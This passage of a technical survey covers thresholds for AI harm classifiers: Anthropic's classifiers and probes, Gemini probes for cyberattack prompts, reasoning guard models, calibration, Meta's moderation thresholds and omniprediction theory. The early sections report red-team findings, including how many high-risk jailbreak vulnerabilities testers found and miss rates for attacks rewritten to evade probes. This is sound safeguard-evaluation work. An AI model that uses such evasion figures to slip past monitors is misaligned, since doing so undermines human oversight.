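Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% from 2025. Much of that drop can't be due to the new design, because they also built their own version of the old design, set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and found that it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The threshold, rules and underlying models had all changed since 2025.

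Comparing how many attacks get through at similar refusal rates is a better test of the new design. Anthropic paid outside testers to look for high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that obtain detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Production traffic refused | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
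| One classifier that reads the prompt and reply together | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then a classifier combined with the probe | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The newer designs appear better on both counts, but testers found few vulnerabilities. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of at most one. Some of the questions and rewards also differed between the tests.

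The last system uses a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of the chatbot. Of these systems' training losses, the probe's is the closest to one designed for strict false positive rates. The developers average the probe's log-odds at each token over 16 tokens to get a value z at each position. They then weight the cross-entropy at each position in proportion to e^z, with the weights summing to 1 over the exchange.

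If a harmless exchange has three positions with log-odds of −4, 0 and 3, their weights are 0.1%, 4.7% and 95.2%, so nearly all of the loss comes from the false alarm at the third position. In a harmful exchange, an innocent opening gets almost no weight, so the loss barely penalizes the probe for giving it a low score, even though harm follows. Ordinary cross-entropy would push up the score of any opening that harmful and harmless exchanges share.

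Cunningham and colleagues compared versions of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, setting each version's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The version with both averaging and weighting let through the fewest attacks, about 1.4%, and the version with neither let through the most. So the choice of loss mattered at this strict threshold. The comparison doesn't show whether training specifically for the 0.1% rate would help further, because the weights pick out the highest-scoring positions within an exchange, while a loss that targets that rate, such as partial AUC, picks out the highest-scoring harmless exchanges.

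The developers also used the threshold to select the final model, combining two classifiers with the weights that let through the fewest attacks at the 0.1% refusal rate. They chose the weights on the same attacks they used to report the result, so the result is slightly optimistic, although equal weights did almost as well when combining the probe and the larger classifier. Even at the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5, though it let through nearly as few attacks.

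In deployment, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flags 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges sent on. The second classifier therefore handles only a small, difficult share of exchanges, but Anthropic trained it for the whole range, unlike the spam filter's second stage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest generating synthetic examples to teach future classifiers the intended boundary, which would make their training more like the spam filter's.

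### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained on far less data, only 3,175 prompts, of which 62% were attacks. They trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the copy with the lowest weighted error on validation data, using the same weights of 50, 5 and 2 that set the threshold. They also used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 designs, with a similar weighted error as the score. AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best.

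The operating point therefore determined which model they kept. Choosing among random starts reduced weighted test error by 0.8 points on average (median 0.3). The choice of design made a much bigger difference. A typical copy of the best design had a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for a linear probe that averages over tokens.

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing how many attacks the probes missed. They published both sets of results. The table shows the probe design they selected for further experiments.

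| | Weight of 1 on missed attacks | Weight of 5 on missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks within very long prompts missed | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Attacks rewritten to avoid detection missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

Changing this weight also changed which classifier ranked first. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, had the lowest error (2.0%, against 2.6% for the selected probe). With a weight of 1, the probe had a lower error than Flash (0.9% against 1.3%), although Flash made the same decisions both times. Another probe ranked third with a weight of 1 despite missing 92% of the attacks in very long prompts.

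The researchers also tried a measure with hard limits on false positives but found its sudden jumps too confusing. A hard limit is easy to state, but a model that goes from just under it to just over it can drop from first place to last. Google has put probes like these into production but hasn't published their refusal rate there, so the 0.7% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05%.

### More accurate but worse at 1%

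Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, studied whether a guard model should write out its reasoning before it decides. They tested open models in three groups:

- five general models used without further training: Llama-3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion
- three models built to reason: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1
- fine-tuned detectors: a Llama-3-8B trained on about 128,000 safety examples, and Lynx models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which check whether an answer is faithful to its source documents

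The safety tests used prompts from ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, AegisSafetyTest and WildGuardTest, and replies from HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and WildGuardTest. The tests for unfaithful answers used HaluBench, which combines six question-answering datasets. The score was the probability that the model gave to "Unsafe" (or "FAIL") as its verdict, either immediately or after writing its reasoning.

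The results for Llama-3-8B on the safety tests show that accuracy can be very misleading. The accuracy of the fine-tuned model without reasoning can be calculated from the changes the paper reports.

| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned, no reasoning | 80.0% | 31.8% |
| Not fine-tuned, with reasoning | 77.7% | 29.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no reasoning | 76.9% | 40.0% |
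| Fine-tuned, with reasoning | 80.6% | 13.8% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the most accurate version has the lowest recall and the least accurate has the highest. With reasoning, the fine-tuned model catches 76.9% of harmful items at its default threshold, but flags 15.3% of harmless ones. Its recall falls to 46.0% at a false positive rate of 5%, 32.2% at 3% and 13.8% at 1%. On HarmBench and XSTest, it catches no harmful items at 1%.

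Classifiers with nearly the same area under the whole ROC curve can also have quite different recall at low false positive rates. For Qwen2.5-32B, the area averages 0.882 with reasoning and 0.879 without, and recall at a false positive rate of 15% is 78.1% either way. But at a false positive rate of 1%, recall is 24.1% with reasoning and 36.1% without.

Detection of unfaithful answers followed a similar pattern overall. With reasoning, the fine-tuned detector's recall fell from 82.9% at its default threshold to 35.4% at a 1% false positive rate. But reasoning helped on one of the six datasets, CovidQA, where QwQ-32B detected 70.6% of unfaithful answers at a 1% false positive rate with reasoning and 26.6% without. The false positive rate there with reasoning was only 2.4% even at the default threshold.

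These are older open models, and several of the test sets concentrate on borderline items, so the recall figures don't predict what a current commercial guard would achieve on ordinary traffic. The comparison between the two modes is more informative because both were tested with the same models and items.

### Scores stuck at 0 and 1

Chegini and colleagues trace the lost recall to overconfidence. They stopped the models at several points in their reasoning and measured the probability of "Unsafe" at each one. For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. The average over all false positives also rose steadily as the reasoning went on.

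Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so overconfidence alone can't explain why reasoning can lower it. Reasoning lowers recall when it moves some harmless items above harmful ones, or when it pushes so many scores to the limit that they become equal.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 harmful items and 20 of 1,000 harmless items score 1, the highest possible score. A threshold that flags them has 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate. If a platform allows a false positive rate of at most 1%, it has to raise the threshold above 1, which flags nothing. Flagging a random half of the tied items would instead give, on average, 40% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

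*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found an extreme case in GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons about text and images. Of its scores, 99.8% were 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when its false positive rate was limited to 1%. Na ran the models in bfloat16, a number format that rounds any probability above about 0.998 to 1. If rounding caused some of the tied scores, storing the log-odds more precisely would separate them without extra computation.

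Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, has 2 billion parameters and gives a score in a single pass, without reasoning. It was trained on the same 123,093 examples as the reasoning guard, with the written reasoning removed. On harmful replies, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall at the default threshold, was 77.3, compared with 76.6 for the reasoning guard. It took 68 milliseconds per verdict, while the reasoning guard took 10 seconds. On harmful prompts, the reasoning guard scored higher, with 78.7 to ResponseGuard's 75.9, mostly because of prompts with images.

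ResponseGuard's scores were also well calibrated, with an average gap of 4.3 points between confidence and accuracy, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5. But Na does not report its recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Its scores are spread out enough to set a threshold at that rate, but they may still rank some harmless replies above harmful ones. In a test that checked replies sentence by sentence with a threshold of 0.5, ResponseGuard stopped 95% of harmful replies before they finished, but it also stopped 28.5% of harmless ones, which is far too many for a commercial chatbot.

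Asking a model to state its confidence as a number also creates tied scores, because models use only a few round numbers. Chegini and colleagues compared these stated scores with token probabilities for QwQ-32B, using the same prompts.

| Recall at a 1% false positive rate, QwQ-32B | No reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

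When models did not reason, using their stated confidence as the score detected no harmful content at 1% on five of the nine safety test sets. The two kinds of score still ranked items similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8, so comparing the full rankings would not have revealed this failure.

Two remedies that need no retraining helped somewhat. Telling the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, but across the tests, answering without reasoning generally still worked better. Averaging the scores from answering with and without reasoning worked well for detecting unfaithful answers, reaching 79.2% on CovidQA, more than either mode alone. On the safety tests, averaging changed recall at 1% by only −3 to +1 points across the five general models, compared with leaving out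 the reasoning.

Averaging several runs of a reasoning guard might also break ties, as it did for GPT-4o's email scores. But Na found that a second run changed only 2.5% of GuardReasoner-VL's verdicts on text, so averaging would help only if the guard's false alarms were among that 2.5%.

### What calibration studies add

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that the nine guard models it tested were overconfident, as were the six general-purpose models that Hu tested in *Safety-Flag*. A platform that sets its threshold to stay within a maximum false positive rate can mostly ignore this overconfidence, as long as the scores still have enough distinct values near the threshold.

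Hu also found that the preferred model changes with how common harm is and how serious a miss is. Two of Google's prompted classifiers show why. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.25% of ordinary prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 0.20% and missed 16.0%. If these rates are accurate, Flash catches 74 more of every 1,000 attacks but wrongly flags 50 more of every 100,000 ordinary prompts.

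If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, Flash is the better choice when a missed attack is at least about 7 times as bad as a false alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, that ratio rises to about 67. Neither calculation involves retraining a model or changing its threshold, so a platform that serves several kinds of traffic may do better by choosing among existing models than by training a new one.

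### Where is misspecification plausible?

Linear probes are the clearest candidates. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their data and found that more examples didn't improve it. More data should have helped if random error were the main problem, so the limit must lie in the probe's linear form, the activations or the labels. The activations matter at least somewhat, because probes that read fewer layers did worse.

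Kramár and colleagues compared probes on 12 public classification tasks unrelated to cyberattacks, using a small open model, Gemma-2 9B. The median area under the ROC curve was 0.975 for a probe with a small neural network and learned token weights, and 0.944 for logistic regression. Each task used the same kind of data for training and testing, so a change in the data can't explain the gap. Part of the gap may come from how the better probe combines tokens rather than from its ability to draw curved boundaries.

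The formula a probe uses to combine token scores can be seriously misspecified, and a loss that gives more weight to the threshold can't fix that. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens with log-odds of +5 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens that otherwise have log-odds of −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Google's linear probe, which averages in this way, missed 99% of attacks within very long prompts. Taking the maximum instead avoids this dilution but causes more false positives on long prompts, which have more chances to produce one high score. With its threshold set on short prompts, one such probe flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of very long ones.

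The evidence is mixed on whether small fine-tuned guards make mistakes because they lack capacity or because of random error. Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data. Larger ones caught more attacks at the same false positive rate and generally flagged fewer of the difficult chemistry questions at the same detection rate, which suggests that small guards lack the capacity to draw the boundary correctly. But adding training data also helped, so random error was still a problem, and a noisier loss might have made it worse.

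Label errors can look like misspecification, and they do the most damage when training targets a strict false-positive budget. With 100,000 supposedly harmless training examples, a loss for a 0.1% budget concentrates on the 100 that score highest. If the language model that wrote the examples made 200 of them harmful by mistake, a good classifier could score those 200 highest, and training would then lower the scores of content the classifier should catch.

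Anthropic's automated attack generator also produced "harmless" examples, but in preliminary experiments many of these were so close to the restricted categories that they made the data noisier. Anthropic did not use the generator's data for its 2025 chemical weapons classifiers. Kramár and colleagues likewise suspect that labelling errors explain some of their probes' mistakes.

### Changing the replies instead of the classifier

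An operator that controls both the chatbot and its filter can also use Boundary Guidance, which trains the chatbot rather than the filter. The chatbot learns to avoid replies that score near the filter's decision boundary, so fewer replies fall in the range where the filter is least reliable.

Suppose a filter misclassifies 20% of replies near its threshold and 1% of all others. If 5% of replies are near the threshold, its overall error rate is 1.95%. If training the chatbot halves the share of replies near the threshold, the error rate falls to about 1.5%, with no change to the filter. This assumes that the filter's error rate on all other replies stays at 1%. A chatbot that learned to write harmful replies with low scores would break that assumption, so the operator would need to check a sample of the replies that pass easily.

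The method can't help with a filter on users' prompts, because the operator doesn't write the prompts. For replies, Cunningham and colleagues propose a related idea as future work, feeding the classifier's signals directly into the chatbot's choice of words.

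## What if one classifier must serve several thresholds?

A platform may use one harm score for several decisions, each with its own threshold. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. According to Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards*, the company demotes posts that its systems predict are likely violations but nobody has confirmed. Facebook (2020) set a higher bar for automatic removal, an "extremely high likelihood" of a violation.

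These thresholds follow from costs in the same way as a single one does. Suppose the costs per post are:

| | Post is harmful | Post is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 10 | 0 |
| Demote | 3 | 3 |
| Remove | 0 | 30 |

If p is the probability that the post is harmful, leaving it up has an expected loss of 10p, demoting it has a loss of 3, and removing it has an expected loss of 30(1 − p). The platform should leave the post up if p is below 0.3, remove it if p is above 0.9, and demote it in between. (A human review that had a loss of 3 and always gave the right answer would have the same two thresholds.) A misspecified model that is accurate near 0.3 may be inaccurate near 0.9.

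The thresholds can also change. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025) says that how much Meta demotes content can depend on the system's confidence and the poster's past violations, and that Meta may temporarily adjust enforcement in one region or during a critical event. Companies that sell access to a classifier let their customers choose the thresholds. Google's *Safety and content filters* says developers who use Gemini can choose "block few", "block some" or "block most" for each of four types of harm. OpenAI suggests using its moderation results to filter content, fill review queues and intervene with accounts that keep submitting flagged material, and a developer could want a different threshold for each use.

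In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, partly by requiring its systems to be more confident before they removed a post. In July it dropped 14 of its demotion guidelines (Meta, *Content Distribution Guidelines*, 2025). By August it had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Worldwide, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026, those shares were about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

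These figures don't isolate the effect of the thresholds, because Meta also changed its rules, its models and its review process. Bugs can affect such figures too, and one briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

A classifier that removes posts with 91% precision can have a removal threshold well below 0.91. Suppose half of all removed posts are 99% likely to be violations and the other half are spread evenly between 67% and 99%. The average likelihood, and therefore the precision, is 91%, even though the threshold is 0.67.

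### One general-purpose score

The simplest approach is to train the classifier on log loss or the Brier score, recalibrate it, and apply each threshold to the same scores. A policy change then only requires changing a threshold.

How well one classifier serves several thresholds on average depends on which cost thresholds come up and how the operator turns each one into a decision threshold. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) shows that common performance measures correspond to different ways of doing this. If the operator uses each cost threshold c directly as the decision threshold, and every c between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the expected cost is the Brier score. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) fits an operator who uses only the order of the scores, letting through the lowest-scoring share c of items and flagging the rest.

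They compared a naive Bayes model (AUC 0.79, Brier score 0.33) with a decision tree (AUC 0.67, Brier score 0.24). The table shows the expected cost when every value of c is equally likely.

| How the operator sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to c | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that a share c of items gets through | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Naive Bayes does worse when the operator treats its scores as probabilities, because they are poor ones. It does better when the operator uses only the order of the scores, because it ranks items better. An operator who could find the best threshold for every c would do better still. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proved that the expected cost would then equal the part of the Brier score that remains after ideal isotonic recalibration.

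For moderation, AUC describes a very strange operator. With c = 0.1, this operator flags 90% of all traffic, however rare harm is. If a share π of items is harmful, the expected cost is

1/3 − π(1 − π)(2 · AUC − 1).

With π = 0.5 and an AUC of 0.79, this gives the 0.188 in the table. With one harmful item in 1,000, replacing a useless model (AUC = 0.5) with a perfect one (AUC = 1) lowers the cost only from 0.3333 to 0.3323, because the operator still flags half of all traffic on average. The Brier score corresponds to a more sensible use of the scores, but it gives thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5 as much weight as those between 0.8 and 0.9, even if no customer uses the first range.

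### Weighting the thresholds that users are likely to have

A platform that knows roughly which thresholds its users have can train on a loss weighted towards those thresholds. Researchers also use such weights to evaluate models. Sharma cites a weighted Brier score from 2024, which averages over the threshold preferences of doctors who use a risk model.

The weights have to go inside the integral over thresholds. Multiplying the squared error by a weight that depends on the score gives a different loss, which can reward scores that differ from the true probability. Suppose a developer wants to emphasize low scores and multiplies the squared error by 2 − q, where q is the score. For an item with a true probability of 0.30, the expected loss is 0.357 if the model outputs 0.30 and 0.350 if it outputs 0.37.

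In online advertising, the threshold changes with every auction. A website shows an ad if the advertiser's bid per click, b, times the predicted probability of a click is at least A, the value of the best rival ad, so the threshold is A/b. Hummel and McAfee (2017), in *Loss Functions for Predicted Click-Through Rates in Auctions for Online Advertising*, derived the loss that measures the value lost through wrong predictions. It is equivalent to the squared error if rival bids are spread evenly. Real bids are closer to a log-normal distribution, under which large errors lose little more value than moderate ones, because raising the prediction for an ad that already wins almost every auction rarely changes the outcome. This loss isn't convex, so they built a convex approximation. Matching the loss to the auctions helped in their simulations with misspecified models, but they expect the gain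 to be small.

For harm classifiers, someone also has to decide how much each user counts. Elliott and colleagues compare this to a social planner's problem, in which one decision-maker weighs the interests of a whole group, and cite work by Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu on group decisions. In another of their examples, a government screening imported species has to weigh the interests of the public, for whom an invasive species can be devastating, against those of importers, who lose more from a wrongful ban.

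Suppose a moderation service has 100 customers: 99 small forums with c near 0.8, which send 10% of the messages it checks, and one children's app with c near 0.2, which sends the other 90%. Weighting by customer puts 99% of the weight near 0.8, while weighting by message puts 90% of it near 0.2. A single platform that knows its costs can use them to set the weights instead. In the table of costs above, the two possible errors in choosing between leaving a post up and demoting it cost 7 and 3, a total of 10. The errors in choosing between demotion and removal cost 3 and 27, a total of 30. The removal threshold of 0.9 should therefore get three times the weight of the demotion threshold of 0.3.

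### The envelope loss

Sharma designed the envelope loss for providers that know what kinds of customers they have but not how many of each. The thresholds of customer group k have density f_k(t), and F(t) is the highest of these densities at t. The weights w(t) in the training loss must add up to m + B, and each must be at least m so that no threshold is ignored.

The regret of group k and the regret on the training loss are the same integral over thresholds, except that the first uses the weights f_k(t) and the second uses w(t). So if F(t) is never more than M times w(t), no group's regret can be more than M times the regret on the training loss. The weights with the smallest possible multiplier M are

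w(t) = max{m, F(t)/M},

with M chosen so that the weights add up to m + B.

In Sharma's example, one group's thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 (density 2), and another's between 0.75 and 1 (density 4). With m = B = 1, the total weight has to be 2, so

½ · (2/M) + ¼ · 1 + ¼ · (4/M) = 2,

which gives M = 8/7. The table compares the result with two simpler choices, equal weights everywhere and the minimum of 1 plus the average of the two densities.

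| Weights | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (Brier score) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the groups | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4/3 |
| Envelope | 7/4 | 1 | 7/2 | 8/7 |

A lower multiplier does not guarantee lower regret. The bound is the multiplier times the regret on the training loss, and changing the loss also changes the fitted classifier and its regret. Sharma tested this in the two-feature simulation described earlier, with three groups whose thresholds centred on 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The envelope's multiplier was 30% lower than the Brier score's. The table shows the regret of the worst-off group, in thousandths.

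| Training loss | Correct model | Misspecified model |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.268 | 17.70 |
| Brier score | 0.324 | 16.97 |
| Average of the groups | 0.321 | 16.96 |
| Envelope | 0.302 | 16.98 |

With the correct model, log loss led by less than the standard errors of about 0.06, and with the misspecified model, the other three losses were practically tied. The better guarantee therefore produced no measurable improvement over a simple average or even the plain Brier score.

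The guarantee also fails for a fixed threshold. Suppose a platform always uses a threshold of 0.30, and the model scores an item at 0.31 when its true probability is 0.29. The decision regret is 0.01 and the training regret, measured by the Brier score, is 0.02² = 0.0004, so the ratio is 25. If the true probability is 0.299 and the score is 0.301, the ratio is 250. As both values approach the threshold, the decision regret shrinks in proportion to the distance and the training regret in proportion to its square, so no finite multiplier covers every case. The same is true for any weights that stay finite near the threshold.

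The bound is weaker for a single fixed threshold. With the Brier score, regret at that threshold is at most the square root of the training regret, so guaranteeing regret of at most 0.01 requires training regret of at most 0.0001. This matters in moderation because many thresholds are fixed. Google's customers choose from a short menu of thresholds, and a platform may use the same threshold for every removal. Replacing a fixed threshold with a narrow range restores the stronger guarantee, but it then applies to the range, which is a slightly different problem.

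### A separate model for each threshold

A platform with two or three fixed thresholds could instead train a model for each. Separate guard models would multiply the computation required, but the platform can share one large model and train only separate heads, the small final layers that turn its features into scores. A linear head on 4,000 activations adds 4,001 parameters, which is negligible.

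Separate heads can produce contradictory flags. In the earlier example of user-reported messages, suppose the platform demotes at c = 0.20 and removes at c = 0.35. The one-feature model's best demotion rule flags only the most explicit messages, and its best removal rule flags only the bland ones. The platform would therefore remove messages that its demotion head does not flag.

In this case, the contradiction is useful. If the platform always takes the most severe action that any head triggers, it removes bland messages, demotes the most explicit ones and leaves mild swearing alone, which is the right decision for all three. Neither head's simple rule could produce this pattern alone. But contradictions can also come from random error. Two heads that each flag 1% of harmless items can together flag up to 2% if they flag different items.

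If the heads share the same feature weights and differ only in their constants, their decisions cannot contradict each other. But this is equivalent to using one score with two thresholds, so it loses any benefit from training the heads separately.

The larger problem is upkeep. Four types of harm with three blocking levels each would need 12 heads, and the operator would have to retrain and check all of them whenever the underlying model changed. Meta logged 14 rounds of changes to its demotion rules between December 2021 and July 2025. Not all of them moved a threshold, but a company that adjusts enforcement for a few days in one region can hardly train a new head each time. If customers can set any threshold, no fixed set of heads can cover every possible setting.

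### One predictor for every threshold

In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) asked whether a single predictor could do as well at every threshold as a model trained for that threshold. Given a set of rival rules (such as all linear rules) and a family of losses (such as the decision losses for every c), a predictor is an omnipredictor if, for each loss, a simple conversion of its scores does at most ε worse than the best rival. For decision losses, the conversion is a cut at c, so c can change without anyone going back to the training data.

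*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) explains that a predictor that outputs the true probabilities can always serve several thresholds. Surprisingly, a predictor can also do this without matching the true probabilities.

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example much like Hand and Vinciotti's square. It has two features, x₁ and x₂, and a true probability of x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The best rule therefore flags items with x₁ > x₂ at c = 0.5 and items with x₁ > x₂/4 at c = 0.2. No single linear score can produce both boundaries.

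The solution uses multicalibration, an idea from fairness research. The scores must be calibrated, and none of the rival rules can be able to separate harmful from harmless items that have the same score. If a rule would block some of the items scored 0.3, about 30% of that subset must be harmful, just as about 30% of all items with that score must be.

This is enough for decision losses. Within the group scored 0.3, a rival gains an average of 0.3 − c for each item it blocks, whichever items it picks. The rival therefore does best by blocking the whole group if c is below 0.3 and blocking nothing if c is above 0.3. Cutting the scores at c does the same, and this reasoning applies to every other score. Gopalan and colleagues extend the proof to a broad class of convex losses.

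We can use the three kinds of reported message to show how to build such a predictor. We compare it with all the rules that block messages above or below some value of x.

1. Start by giving every message the overall harm rate, 0.24.
2. The rule that blocks only x = 1 picks out messages that are harmful 45% of the time. Give them a score of 0.45, and the others their own average, 0.217.
3. Among the others, the rule that blocks only x = 3 picks out messages that are harmful 30% of the time. Give them 0.30, which leaves 0.05 for x = 2.

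Rivals can no longer detect any difference within a group. Thresholding these scores at c = 0.20 gains 0.085, compared with 0.060 for the best rival. At c = 0.35, it gains 0.010, the same as the best rival. Recalibrating each old score separately gave the same result earlier, but multicalibration uses x itself, so it would also have worked if all three kinds had shared a score.

The procedure finds the true probabilities here, but it isn't guaranteed to in other cases. If no rival can distinguish two kinds of message, the procedure may leave them with the same score even though their true probabilities differ. This causes grouping loss, but no rival outperforms the predictor because of it.

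To match the best blocking rules, however, a platform must include those rules themselves in the test. Gopalan and colleagues show that a predictor can pass the test for a set of functions and still do worse than rules that apply a threshold to those functions. Suppose the three kinds of message are equally common and harmful 50%, 20% and 50% of the time. Harm then has no linear correlation with x, so a predictor that scores every message 0.40 passes a test that uses x alone. But at c = 0.45 this predictor blocks nothing, while the rule that blocks only x = 3 gains 0.017.

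### Data and computation

The amount of data required has fallen quickly. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives methods for both tasks with the best possible dependence on ε. Omniprediction needs less data than multicalibration because it can rely on weaker tests. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the set of rivals, so it is useful only for comparing rows and columns.

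| Task | Labelled items needed | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction | ε^(−2) | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Multicalibration | ε^(−3) | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Omniprediction, an earlier method | ε^(−10) | 10^20 | 10^40 |

The ε^(−2) rate matches the rate for minimizing a single loss, which *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) uses as its baseline. In theory, then, serving every threshold takes little more data than serving one.

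The last column matters when harm is rare. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, switching the filter off has an average error cost of at most 0.001 per message, on the scale where the two error costs add up to 1. A filter that blocks nothing therefore meets a guarantee with ε = 0.01, which makes that guarantee worthless. To lose no more than a tenth of the possible gain, the platform needs ε of about 0.0001. These are worst-case figures, and a platform could lower them by working only on suspicious messages, where harm is more common.

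The number of items needed also depends on how complex the rival rules are. For linear rules, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, which favours a few well-chosen features over thousands of activations. A developer can't check every linear rule, so Gopalan and colleagues assume a search procedure that finds a rule slightly better than guessing whenever some rule is clearly better than guessing. For example, if some rule labels 70% of items correctly, the procedure must find one that labels at least 51% correctly.

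Several earlier methods with good rates chose each score partly at random. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) removed the randomness for proper losses, which include the decision losses used here. Noarov and Roth removed it more generally and showed that their multicalibration method runs in polynomial time.

The problem is harder with more than two outcomes. For k classes, the method in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) needs about ε^(−(k+1)) items. A platform that distinguishes harmless, borderline and severe content would therefore need about 100 million items for ε = 0.01.

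There are also limits when the predictor must learn as messages arrive, without assuming that future messages will resemble past ones. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) includes an impossibility result for all bounded proper losses, which can jump at any threshold. For a finite list of losses, the regret bounds it cites grow only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a platform with three fixed thresholds doesn't face this problem.

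Two related conditions are weaker. Decision calibration requires the predicted losses of decisions made from the scores to match their actual losses. The platform with thresholds at 0.3 and 0.9 meets this condition if the average score equals the share of harmful posts in each of the groups it leaves up, demotes and removes. U-calibration requires an online forecaster to do nearly as well as the best constant forecast under every bounded proper loss. When harm is rare, the best constant forecast usually means blocking nothing. Neither condition guarantees doing as well as the best linear rule.

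### Why the earlier limit still holds

Omniprediction is consistent with the result that a misspecified model has no single best probability estimate, because that result covers only estimates the model can produce. For the model q(x) = θx, an omnipredictor would give the two kinds of message scores of 0.30 and 0.40, but no value of θ produces both scores. Gopalan and colleagues likewise note that no omnipredictor for their two-feature example belongs to the original class.

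The conflict between thresholds therefore disappears only if the platform can run a richer predictor. An AI company that uses a linear probe because it must check every token with little compute may not be able to. A platform that can run a richer predictor should also try an ordinary larger model trained on log loss, whose predictions may be close enough to the true probabilities to serve every threshold.

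The guarantee also covers only the rules chosen for comparison. A predictor that matches every linear rule can still perform worse than a small neural network trained for one threshold. But if a platform has an omnipredictor for linear rules, training a linear model for any one threshold can improve on it by at most ε.
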